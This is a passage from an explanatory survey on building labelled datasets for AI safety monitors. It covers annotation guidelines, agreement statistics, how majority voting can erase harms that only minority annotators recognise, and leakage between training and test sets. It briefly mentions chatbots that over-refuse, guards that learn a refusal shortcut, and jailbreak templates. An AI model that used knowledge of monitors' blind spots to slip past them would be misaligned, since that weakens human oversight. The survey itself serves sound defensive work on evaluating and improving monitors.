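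Telling annotators about a text's author is a risky remedy by itself. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, cautions that it can feed annotators' prejudices instead of suppressing them. A guideline could instead have annotators judge whether people who use the text's dialect would take the words as an insult, and the builder could recruit annotators who know the dialect well enough to tell.

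### Intent, severity and doubt

A guideline also has to specify whether annotators should judge a request by what the user intends or by what a reply could cause. Suppose a man writes that he plans to follow his ex-partner home and asks for the bus times near her office. An annotator who judges intent will label this harmful, but one who judges only the effect of the reply may label it harmless because the reply is just a timetable. Conversely, a user who asks which cleaning products to mix for a stronger bathroom cleaner means no harm, but the wrong answer could poison them. Annotators can judge intent and effect separately, and the benchmark builder can count a case as harmful if either is harmful.

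With only two labels, an annotator may call a mildly belittling reply harmless because "harmful" seems too strong. With a graded scale, the annotator can mark it as a minor harm. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues define three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief, and people recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, and may seriously hurt individuals or have limited effects on groups. Severe harm often affects whole groups and has lasting consequences. Of the unsafe pairs, 13.5 per cent are minor, 72.5 per cent moderate and 14 per cent severe.

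This scale depends partly on how many people a harm affects. Encouraging one person to commit suicide would probably count as moderate, so an operator who blocked only severe cases could let it through.

A scale can also measure whether a reply follows a template. *SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a guideline that the Korean company KT uses to label chatbot replies for training. For replies to potentially harmful prompts, the required elements are a refusal and a reason for it, and the optional ones are general information and words of caution. Annotators count the elements and convert the count to a score from 0 to 4, where 1 or more means safe.

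Counting leaves less room for personal opinion, but it can produce odd labels. A reply that gently urges a suicidal user to seek help but never refuses scores 0 and is labeled unsafe. The scoring table has no deduction for harmful content, so a reply that refuses and then gives dangerous instructions could apparently pass. Monitors trained on such labels could learn the refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues found in several guards.

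Annotators also need a rule for cases they cannot decide. In *SORRY-Bench*, they label a reply "compliance" if it has substantial content that directly resolves the request, and "refusal" otherwise, even if it is nonsense. This keeps the task simple, but a vague reply that contains one useful hint about making a poison may count as a refusal. *FalseReject* (2025), which studies chatbots that refuse too much, lets annotators choose "Not Sure". This option keeps doubtful cases visible only if the builder reviews them. If the builder deletes them, coded hints about self-harm may be among the first examples removed.

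### Asking for opinions or imposing a policy

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive guidelines. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. Under a prescriptive guideline, they apply one policy whether or not they agree with it. Many dataset creators don't deliberately choose either approach, and their labels then mix personal opinion with a policy that nobody has fully written down.

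To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the policy, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
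| Apply the policy, with a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than a request for personal opinions. A builder who gives annotators a one-line definition of each category may therefore believe that the annotators are applying a policy when they are mostly using their own judgment. The experiment covers only one kind of harm, hate speech, on which people differ widely. High agreement also does not show that a policy is good, since annotators can agree perfectly while following a guideline that leaves out a serious harm.

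A prescriptive guideline suits a monitor that enforces an operator's rules, because the operator needs consistent verdicts and outsiders can read the rules and object to them. Disagreement between annotators is useful because it points to an annotator's error or a gap in the guideline. For example, Oesterling and colleagues note that a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote it.

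A descriptive guideline is better for learning what different people consider harmful, or whether users would accept a monitor's decisions. It can expose an insult that only the targeted group recognises, which a policy written by outsiders might omit. But Röttger and colleagues say a representative picture needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, all from the relevant population. A builder could run a small descriptive study first, use it to improve the policy, and then label the full dataset prescriptively.

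Replacing the annotators with a language model does not guarantee that the labels follow the policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as safety judges by changing the definition of "unsafe" in the instructions and counting how often the verdicts changed. The models mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training.

The models were better at using new facts. On 194 English prompts with recent slang or events, explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 by 0.06. A builder can therefore help a model label new slang by explaining it, but should check that the model follows an unusual rule before using its labels.

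### Relabelling part of WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of an existing dataset under a new guideline. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts in WildGuardMix and ran them on the rest. They then selected prompts that were hard to classify, with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

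Six university students relabelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to get, based only on the text. They then chose "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". This scale measures certainty, not severity, so a request for an insult about a hairy back counts as "completely harmful".

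The students could flag prompts that were nonsensical or too ambiguous, or that they did not want to label. The researchers removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations, mostly because of these flags, which left 1,275 different prompts. Some of the most ambiguous or upsetting prompts may therefore be missing.

The researchers reduced the four points to "harmful" and "safe", which reversed 27.5 per cent of the original labels. The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2 per cent of the prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3 per cent. Some of these changes probably correct mistakes, especially where a prompt disguises a harmful request as fiction. But the students also often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.55). If harmful and safe labels were equally common, two students would disagree on about 22.5 per cent of the prompts, which is not far below the share of reversed labels.

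To test the new labels, Ferrao and colleagues trained a small model on labels and a larger model's explanations of them. The mean F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels on the same prompts, with the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Adding the descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822.

The first gain, of 0.011, is weak evidence that the new labels are better. Another model in the paper has an F1 of 0.818, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.807 to 0.830, so the choice of test items alone could shift a score by about as much as the gain. Scores also vary between training runs. When the researchers used a different training method with ten versions of its data, the standard deviation of the mean F1 was 0.010. If the runs in the relabelling test varied as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation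 of 0.014. A gain of 0.011 or more would then occur about one time in five even if both sets of labels were equally good.

Even if the gain were larger, its cause would be uncertain, because the annotators, their instructions and the task of describing intent all differed from the original labelling. The four-point scale may have helped the students think, but the model learned only from the two final labels.

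The result also does not show that guidelines matter little, because the relabelling changed only about 350 labels and the paper's benchmarks, including WildGuardMix's own test set, were labelled under other guidelines. A monitor that learned the students' view of harm perfectly could lose points wherever a benchmark's labels differ from that view. A stronger test would train several monitors on each set of labels and compare their recall for each harm on new prompts labelled under the students' guideline.

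### Labels that nobody assigned by reading

A builder can write a careful guideline and still use many labels that no annotator assigned by following it, because some texts inherit a label from their source. Sabadin and colleagues note that the training data of multilingual guards relies heavily on machine translations of English safety data. If translation turns a threat into a harmless phrase, the phrase may still be labeled "harmful".

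*SORRY-Bench* also contains reworded versions of its harmful requests, but annotators judge each reply against the original wording. If the rewording has changed the meaning, they are judging the reply against a request that the chatbot never received. *CASE-Bench* inherited a rule from the same source. According to its data notes, requests classed as child-related crimes count as unsafe whatever the context. This avoids approving a dangerous request, but an abuser's request gets the same label as one from a social worker who needs to recognise an abuser's methods.

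A label can also come from the instruction that produced the text. Suppose a builder prompts a language model for 50 requests for help with fraud and labels all 50 harmful without reading them. The model may soften some of them, for example by asking how a scam works instead of how to run one. If 10 of the 50 are harmless, a monitor that classifies every request correctly will have a measured recall of 80 per cent on fraud. Training on the same labels would teach a monitor to flag requests from people who want to protect themselves from scams.

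Han and colleagues reduced this risk by having crowdworkers correct replies that did not match the safety score requested from the model. The *CASE-Bench* data includes both whether the researchers meant a context to be safe and how each annotator judged it, so readers can count how often annotators disagreed with the intended label.

Labels from another classifier carry over its blind spots. This is a risk with the real conversations that Rao and colleagues labelled using OpenAI's moderation service. A monitor that learns those blind spots will still score well on any test labelled by the same classifier.

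A builder can look for such errors by recording where each label came from and having people relabel a random sample from each origin, separately for each harm. These people should follow the written guideline without seeing the existing labels. If their labels differ from 5 of 100 existing labels from one origin and 30 of 100 from another, the labels from the second origin need to be redone before anyone trains or tests a monitor on them.

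## Dealing with disagreement between annotators

Even with a detailed guideline, annotators often label the same text differently, and the builder usually has to combine their labels into one before training or testing a monitor. The method of combining them can remove a harm from the data without anyone deciding to exclude it.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators label 100 messages. Both call the same 85 safe and the same 5 unsafe, and each calls 5 more unsafe that the other calls safe. They agree on 90 per cent of the messages, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them called unsafe.

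Agreement is high here mainly because most messages are safe, so two people who flagged messages at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each annotator flagged the same number of messages but chose them at random. Each annotator calls 90 per cent of the messages safe and 10 per cent unsafe, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

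Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ, and D_e is the share that would differ if one paired labels at random from the whole dataset. In the example, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is 0.181, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. But alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. On a graded scale, it can also count a disagreement between "minor" and "severe" as larger than one between "minor" and "moderate".

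Percentage agreement is least informative for rare harms. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of the 10,000 exchanges in the invented dataset as fraud but choose entirely different ones. They still agree on 99 per cent of the exchanges, although kappa is about zero. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a milder case. Raw agreement exceeded 97 per cent for both scams and adult content, but kappa was lower for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently.

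Kappa also depends on how common the harm is. If the two annotators had agreed that 45 messages were safe and 45 were unsafe, and again disagreed on 10, agreement would still be 90 per cent but kappa would be 0.80. An auditor should therefore ask for kappa on each harm, and for the share of flagged items that both annotators flagged.

### Agreement in three widely used datasets

Rao and colleagues report Fleiss' kappas of 0.55, 0.72 and 0.50 on three labelling tasks for the human-labelled test set of WildGuardMix. Two of the three are below the conventional threshold of 0.6. The team also ran GPT-4 on the test set and reread the items where its label differed from the chosen one. That check can find careless mistakes, but not harms that both GPT-4 and the annotators missed.

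*BeaverTails* reports 81.68 per cent agreement on whether a question-answer pair is safe. About 55 per cent of the pairs are unsafe, so if annotators flag at similar rates, chance agreement would be about 51 per cent and kappa roughly 0.63. Agreement on which replies were more harmless was lower, at 60.91 per cent. These figures come from the larger version of the dataset, which has an average of 3.34 labels per pair. The smaller version has only one label per pair, so its labels can't be used to measure agreement.

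NVIDIA's Aegis project relied on repeated checks by its leaders. According to *AEGIS*, three annotators labelled each item, and the leaders re-examined at least 15 of every 100 and sent out corrections with explanations. These corrections can fix mistakes, but they also teach annotators the leaders' interpretation, so high agreement afterwards would partly reflect that training. For the successor dataset, Ghosh and colleagues describe a team of about twelve, four with backgrounds in engineering and eight in creative writing. A team like this could agree that a reply about medication is safe because none of them knows the drug.

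Average agreement across a dataset can also hide low agreement on particular harms. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) reports a kappa of 0.50 for chatbot replies that offend the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for replies that ignore a risk to the user's health. Replies that ignore a health risk often contain no offensive words, so annotators have to notice what the chatbot failed to say.

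### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear policies and differences in values. Annotators can also disagree because an item is ambiguous without a fact they need. Each cause calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator judges the user's message instead of the reply | One person's labels repeatedly break a clear rule | Train the annotator and relabel the items |
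| Unclear guideline | The rules do not say whether changing the subject is a safe reply | Agreement rises when the builder adds a rule | Revise the guideline |
| Ambiguous item | Red liquid in a picture could be paint or blood | Agreement rises when annotators learn the missing fact | Add context or a rule for missing facts |
| Different values or experience | Some annotators recognise an insult that others take as a joke | Disagreement persists after everyone understands the rule and the facts | Decide whose judgment should count |

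*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), the source of the picture in the third row, analyses 5,372 comments by people rating AI-generated images. The picture was generated from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man. Most raters called it violent, but some pointed out that the red was described as paint. Other comments mentioned fear or distress, but the task had no category for these. Disagreement can therefore also reveal a gap in the taxonomy. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments do not show how common these reactions were.

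Revising a guideline can greatly increase agreement. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three sets of 50 documents. After each set they discussed their disagreements, and the researchers revised the guideline. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then 0.88. The unclear guideline probably caused much of the early disagreement, but annotators may also have learned to give the answer their colleagues expected. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), a study of hate speech labelling, warns that training annotators can increase agreement while removing meaningful differences in how people interpret speech.

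A target for kappa makes this problem worse. *PsyGUARD* (2024) describes a dataset for detecting suicide risk in counselling. The project used majority voting, had the three annotators discuss any item they had all labelled differently, and sent back every batch with a kappa below 0.6 for revision. Annotators can meet this target by reading more carefully or by adopting the most common label. If only one of them had noticed a veiled reference to suicide, the second approach would replace that annotator's label with the one the others chose.

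### Inferring an annotator's policy from their labels

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often give reasons that did not drive their decisions. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's implicit policy from the labels alone.

The researchers first had GPT-4o list the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, and condensed these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An automatic system then marked which concepts appear in each text. For each annotator, the researchers trained a small model that predicts the annotator's labels from the concepts. One version assigns weights to concepts, and another learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present". Both versions treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. Because every annotator's model uses the same concepts, the researchers can compare the rules directly.

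In a test of the method, GPT-4o was instructed to label texts once as an annotator who considers weapons safe and once as one who considers drugs safe. The small models recovered the difference between these two annotators. On labels from five language models, the small models predicted between 71 and 83 per cent correctly, depending on the annotator, the dataset and the version.

The same five models, two from OpenAI and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, also disagreed with each other, with every pair giving conflicting labels to 10 to 20 per cent of the BeaverTails samples. The researchers estimate that relabelling the smaller version of BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. This estimate is rough because the study concentrated on the drugs and weapons category and used language models as annotators. Earlier work suggests that people disagree with each other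 more than models do.

The method revealed more when applied to human labels. The researchers compared rules learned from each annotator's labels with rules learned from experts' labels for the same conversations. Some annotators misunderstood the task and called a reply unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, two cases the guideline had left unresolved.

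The rules show what annotators disagree about, but not why. An annotator who flags every change of subject may have misread the guideline or may believe that a chatbot should challenge dangerous claims. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policies and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Their human data covers only 350 conversations, so some rules may reflect one or two unusual examples. A builder can use the rules to choose which cases to discuss with annotators.

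### How a majority vote removes a harm

Most benchmark builders settle disagreement by majority vote, whatever its cause. Suppose ten annotators judge a message containing a coded insult. All three annotators from the group it targets flag it, but only one of the other seven does. The message gets four flags out of ten, so it is labeled "safe".

Now suppose the builder recruits five people from the targeted group and five others, who flag the message at the same rates. The expected number of flags is

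$$5 \times 1 + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 5.7$$

which makes the label "unsafe". The message and the guideline are the same, and only the mix of annotators has changed. The result is still not certain for any one panel. There is a 46 per cent chance that none of the other five flags the message, which would leave a tie.

If g is the targeted group's share of the annotators, the expected share of flags is g + (1 − g)/7. This exceeds one half only when g is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If the group makes up less than that share of the general population, recruiting more annotators from the general population only makes the label "safe" more certain. With a small panel, the label depends heavily on chance. If the builder picks three of the original ten annotators at random, the message gets the label "unsafe" one time in three.

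If annotators vote that most insults of this kind are harmless, the monitor learns to pass them, and a test set labelled the same way will not reveal the problem. Leaving out disputed items also hides it. In the 100-message example, keeping only messages on which both annotators agree would remove 10 of the 15 that at least one had flagged. Rao and colleagues filtered by agreement when they labelled replies to XSTest prompts. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes difficult cases from the test.

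### How much groups differ

The example assumes a large difference between groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides far more labels per conversation than usual, which makes it possible to measure real differences. One part of DICES has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A group of 123 people in the United States, with a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, each rated every conversation. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering too quickly or giving every conversation the same label.

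Safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the majority on 34 per cent of them. The experts called a conversation unsafe when the majority called it safe in 30 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. A majority vote would therefore have removed about 105 of the experts' unsafe labels. Some of the gap may reflect the experts' knowledge of the policy, which also covered matters such as endorsing brands.

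*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with those for another 990 conversations judged by raters in India and the United States. The statistical model separated the effects of group membership from those of individual raters' habits and each conversation's content. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. For example, an East Asian woman's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of a white man.

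The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20 per cent for benign conversations to 53 per cent for extreme ones, while for white raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Quality control can also remove minority views. The researchers treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign that a rater might be unreliable, although they checked each case by hand before excluding anyone.

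For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. Raters from 20 to 30 of these combinations rated each image. Overall reliability was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

Average differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and for a Black rater compared with a white rater it was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

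Small average differences between groups of raters can still change the labels of particular items. The researchers simulated panels of five raters from one group and panels of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images about bias, the panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6 per cent, that the other panels would probably have passed. A monitor trained on the other panels' labels would learn that these images are harmless. Two automatic classifiers and a group of raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful.

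Group membership only roughly predicts how one person will judge harm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. The content of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model included combinations of traits. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies also found that individual habits and moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. But that information is hard to collect at scale, so demographic groups remain a useful substitute. The STAR exercise gives more direct evidence that group membership matters for hate speech, since annotators from the targeted group flagged more violations than others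 did.

### Language models as annotators

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found no consistent bias towards the views of the majority when language models labelled data. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, using three prompts for each dataset. They compared the resulting 75,223 labels with those of individual human annotators.

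The models agreed slightly more often with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreement with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the human annotators was by far the strongest predictor of a mismatch between a model and a person. This is partly inevitable, because when annotators split evenly over a text, any label will contradict half of them.

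This is good evidence that language models do not always agree with the majority group. It is weaker evidence that they reflect every group's view of harm, because the researchers used broad divisions such as white and non-white. Averages can also hide misses on particular harms. Suppose a model agrees equally often with two groups on 95 per cent of texts, but matches only the second group on the remaining 5 per cent. Its overall agreement with the two groups would differ by only 5 percentage points, yet it would miss every harm in those remaining texts that only the first group recognises. Brown and colleagues did not test for this pattern, so a builder should check for it by comparing labels on each harm separately.

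Telling a model to answer as a member of a group is a poor substitute for asking people. When Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model, the correlation between its scores and the ratings of the group it imitated rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. A larger model might do better, but they did not test one.

Builders who use model-written labels often have people check a sample, and the measured agreement depends on whether they count individual judgments or majority verdicts. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten people checked each sampled item against the relevant safety rule. On chatbot replies, individual judgments matched the model's label 72.6 per cent of the time, while the majority verdict matched it 82.7 per cent of the time. The second figure is higher because it leaves out dissenting judgments, so a builder should report both.

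### Alternatives to the majority vote

A builder can handle the coded insult in several other ways. The table assumes the original ten annotators, four of whom flagged it.

| Method | Result for the insult | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert adjudication | Whatever the expert decides | An expert who recognises the insult |
| Soft label | 0.4 | Several labels per item |
| Models of individual annotators | A predicted verdict for each person | Many labels from each person |
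| Jury with five from each group | "Unsafe", with about 5.7 expected flags | A decision about who sits on the jury |
| Scores by level of agreement | Stays in the test as a disputed item | The individual votes |

Expert adjudication suits harms that take specialist knowledge to recognise, and it lets one person apply a policy consistently. In DICES it would have kept many unsafe labels that the majority vote removed, but it would also have discarded the unsafe labels in the 4 per cent of conversations that the majority flagged and the experts did not. Wang and colleagues note that in STAR, arbitrators reviewed disagreements along with the annotators' written reasons, so a dissenter could explain an insult that the arbitrator would otherwise have missed.

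A soft label records the share of annotators who flagged an item. The loss is lowest when the monitor's score equals this share, so the monitor learns to score an insult that four of ten annotators flagged at about 0.4, instead of the 0 that a majority vote would give. An operator can then catch the insult by lowering the threshold. But a soft label does not record who flagged the item. An insult that every annotator from the targeted group recognised can get the same label as a harmless joke that four careless annotators flagged.

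Graded scores match people's judgments better than yes-or-no verdicts. Li and colleagues found that WildGuard's verdicts differed from human ratings by an average of 0.403 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was worse than random guessing (0.386). Its probabilities differed by 0.364. WildGuard was not trained on soft labels, so this result supports keeping graded scores but does not show how much training on soft labels would improve them.

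Modeling each annotator individually can preserve more information. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for 50 other prompts were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.254 when they gave it the average ratings instead. But collecting 100 ratings from every annotator is expensive, and even if the predictions for each annotator are accurate, the builder must still decide how to combine them.

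Jury learning, an earlier proposal that Oesterling and colleagues compare with their own work, lets the builder choose whose judgments count. The builder trains a model to predict how individual annotators would judge an item, chooses the makeup of a jury and combines the predicted verdicts. For abuse aimed at a small group, members of that group can make up a larger share of the jury than of the general population. A majority vote also weights groups, usually by how many members of each happened to be recruited, but some people will see deliberate overrepresentation as unfair. A more serious problem is that predictions for a group are unreliable if the data includes only a few of its members.

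Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the rules learned from the majority. The monitor would then flag anything unsafe under either set of rules. This protects small groups but can raise many false alarms. If ten groups' sets of rules each wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless messages, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 18 per cent.

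A builder can report scores by level of agreement without settling every dispute. Suppose a test has 500 harmful items, of which 400 were unanimous and 100 had only a narrow majority. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the unanimous items and 50 per cent of the others has an overall recall of 86 per cent, which hides its weakness on disputed harms. The builder should also report results for items that a minority flagged, because the usual test counts them as harmless. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* uses a simple version of this check. It repeats an analysis of scams three times, counting a post as a scam if at least one, at least two or all three annotators flagged it.

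### The monitor still has to decide

One objection to these methods is that a monitor in use must either block a message or let it through, even when annotators disagree about it. Another is that an annotator who rejects the operator's policy should not be able to change how the monitor applies it.

The operator does have to decide, but the dataset builder does not have to make that decision in advance by discarding votes. Suppose a missed harm costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f. If the operator treats the monitor's score as the probability of harm, flagging is the better choice when the score exceeds

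$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is 0.2, so a monitor that scores an insult at 0.4 will flag it. An operator who weighs these errors differently can set another threshold, or send disputed messages to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. If the monitor had been trained only on the majority's label, it would have learned to score the insult as harmless, and operators could not easily correct that.

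Treating a share of votes as a probability is a simplification, because the three people who recognised the insult may be right. A lower threshold also cannot make up for annotators the builder never recruited. If all the annotators had come from outside the targeted group, only about one in seven would have flagged the insult, giving it a soft label of about 0.14. The monitor would then have let it through even at a threshold of 0.2.

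## Finding overlap between training and test data

After labeling the data, the builder divides it into a training set and a test set. The two sets overlap when the training data contains exact or near copies of test items, which researchers also call leakage or contamination. A monitor may have memorized these items, which inflates its score.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research that uses language models, reports leakage in 57 per cent of the papers it covers. It also measures the effect of leakage by training a model to find vulnerabilities in program code and adding increasing shares of the test set to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share added.

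Overlap can hide a monitor's weakness on a rare harm while barely changing the overall score. In the invented dataset, the monitor caught 10 of the 50 fraud exchanges. Suppose 20 of those 50 had also been in its training data and it had memorised them all. If it still caught a fifth of the other 30, it would flag 26 in total. Recall on fraud would rise from 20 to 52 per cent, but pooled recall only from 90.8 to 91.1 per cent. Rare harms may be especially prone to overlap, because builders who are short of examples are likely to take them from existing datasets. An auditor should therefore measure overlap separately for each harm.

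### How test items reach the training data

Many safety datasets contain several replies to each prompt. Suppose a large dataset has three per prompt, and the builder holds out a random tenth of the rows for testing. A test item's prompt is absent from the training data only if both of its other replies also went into the test set. The chance that the prompt occurs in training as well is therefore

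$$1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$$

or 99 per cent. With m replies per prompt and a share h held out, it is 1 − h^(m−1).

If the same prompts appear in the training and test data, a monitor can use them to predict labels even when the replies differ. Suppose half the prompts get harmful replies nine times in ten and the other half only one time in ten. A monitor that ignored the reply and copied the label of the prompt's other replies in the training data, guessing if they disagreed, would be right about 82 per cent of the time. On new prompts it would have to guess every time, and would be right half the time.

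*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) shows how easily training and test data can overlap. The researchers pooled the published training and test sets for BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, sampled from them, and made new splits with the same balance of labels. BeaverTails has about 20 labelled rows for each prompt, and balancing the labels does not keep a prompt's replies in the same split. For a third dataset, the researchers did keep all items with the same goal in one split.

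Datasets can also overlap because they were built from the same older set. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard models, PKU-SafeRLHF includes prompts from BeaverTails, which had reused the 2022 red-team prompts. A builder who trains on one of these datasets and tests on another may therefore use some of the same prompts for both.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured the overlap between a corpus of safety text and three tests of whether chat models refuse harmful requests. They built the corpus from sources that included BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. It contained 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails evaluation prompts, 185 of them as exact matches, but only 2 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 3 of 200 from XSTest.

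The researchers tested whether this corpus helped a model keep refusing harmful requests after further training. The estimated benefit, averaged over the three tests, was 9.1 percentage points on all prompts and 8.2 without the overlapping ones. This 0.9-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the overlap did not create the result.

A dataset's own training and test sets may also overlap. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that earlier studies drew their training data from the BeaverTails training set and their evaluation data from its test set, but the resulting splits overlapped. The paper introduces three new splits with no items in common.

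When prompts follow the same pattern, near-copies can also end up in both the training and test data. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11 per cent at 0.99. Jailbreak templates, reusable passages that an attacker can wrap around any request, have a similar effect. If the same template appears in both training and test data, a monitor can detect it without interpreting the request inside.

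A translated or paraphrased test item can appear in the training data without sharing any words with the original. People also type benchmark questions into chatbots, whose logs may later become training data, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He reports that the Tülu 3 developers found prompts from safety tests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

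### Splitting by prompt or source

To prevent the first kind of overlap, the builder can assign whole prompts to the training or test set instead of individual rows. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) describes a simple way to do this across BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0. The researchers standardised each prompt's capitals and spacing, then applied a hash function, which turns a text into a short code and always gives identical texts the same code. The code determined whether the prompt went into training (70 per cent), validation (15) or testing (15). All replies to a prompt therefore went into the same set, even if the prompt occurred in more than one dataset.

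This method separates a prompt from its paraphrases, because they have different codes. If the builder knows which items are versions of one another, those items should stay in the same split. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, kept each prompt in the same split as its five rewordings in different dialects. It also put about a tenth of each of its 20 safety categories into the test set, because splitting by group alone could leave a rare harm with no test cases.

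If the builder knows only where the items came from, everything from one author, template or older dataset can go on the same side of the split. The test set then contains fewer independent cases than rows. Splitting by source within a collection is also a weaker test than holding out whole datasets, because the same team may have chosen and labelled all the sources.

### Methods for detecting overlap

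A builder who receives data from elsewhere has to search for overlap. The usual methods run from cheap and literal to expensive and approximate.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | What the builder sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical texts | Any change of wording | How to standardise the text, and a minimum length |
| n-gram containment | Copied passages, even inside longer texts | Paraphrases and translations | The length n and the share that must match |
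| MinHash | Texts that are nearly the same throughout | Paraphrases, and short prompts inside long texts | A similarity cut-off, often 0.8 |
| Embedding similarity | Many paraphrases | Rewordings that score below the cut-off | A similarity cut-off, often about 0.9 |

An exact hash check converts each training and test text into a code and looks for matching codes. Builders usually remove punctuation and extra spaces first, since a stray comma changes the code. They may also ignore very short texts. When Oblakov and colleagues compared their training data with two Russian test sets, the only exact matches were three two-word greetings, which don't show whether the guard had seen the harmful items.

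An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, or sometimes characters. Containment is the share of a test item's n-grams that also occur in a training text:

$$C = \frac{|G_{\text{test}} \cap G_{\text{train}}|}{|G_{\text{test}}|}$$

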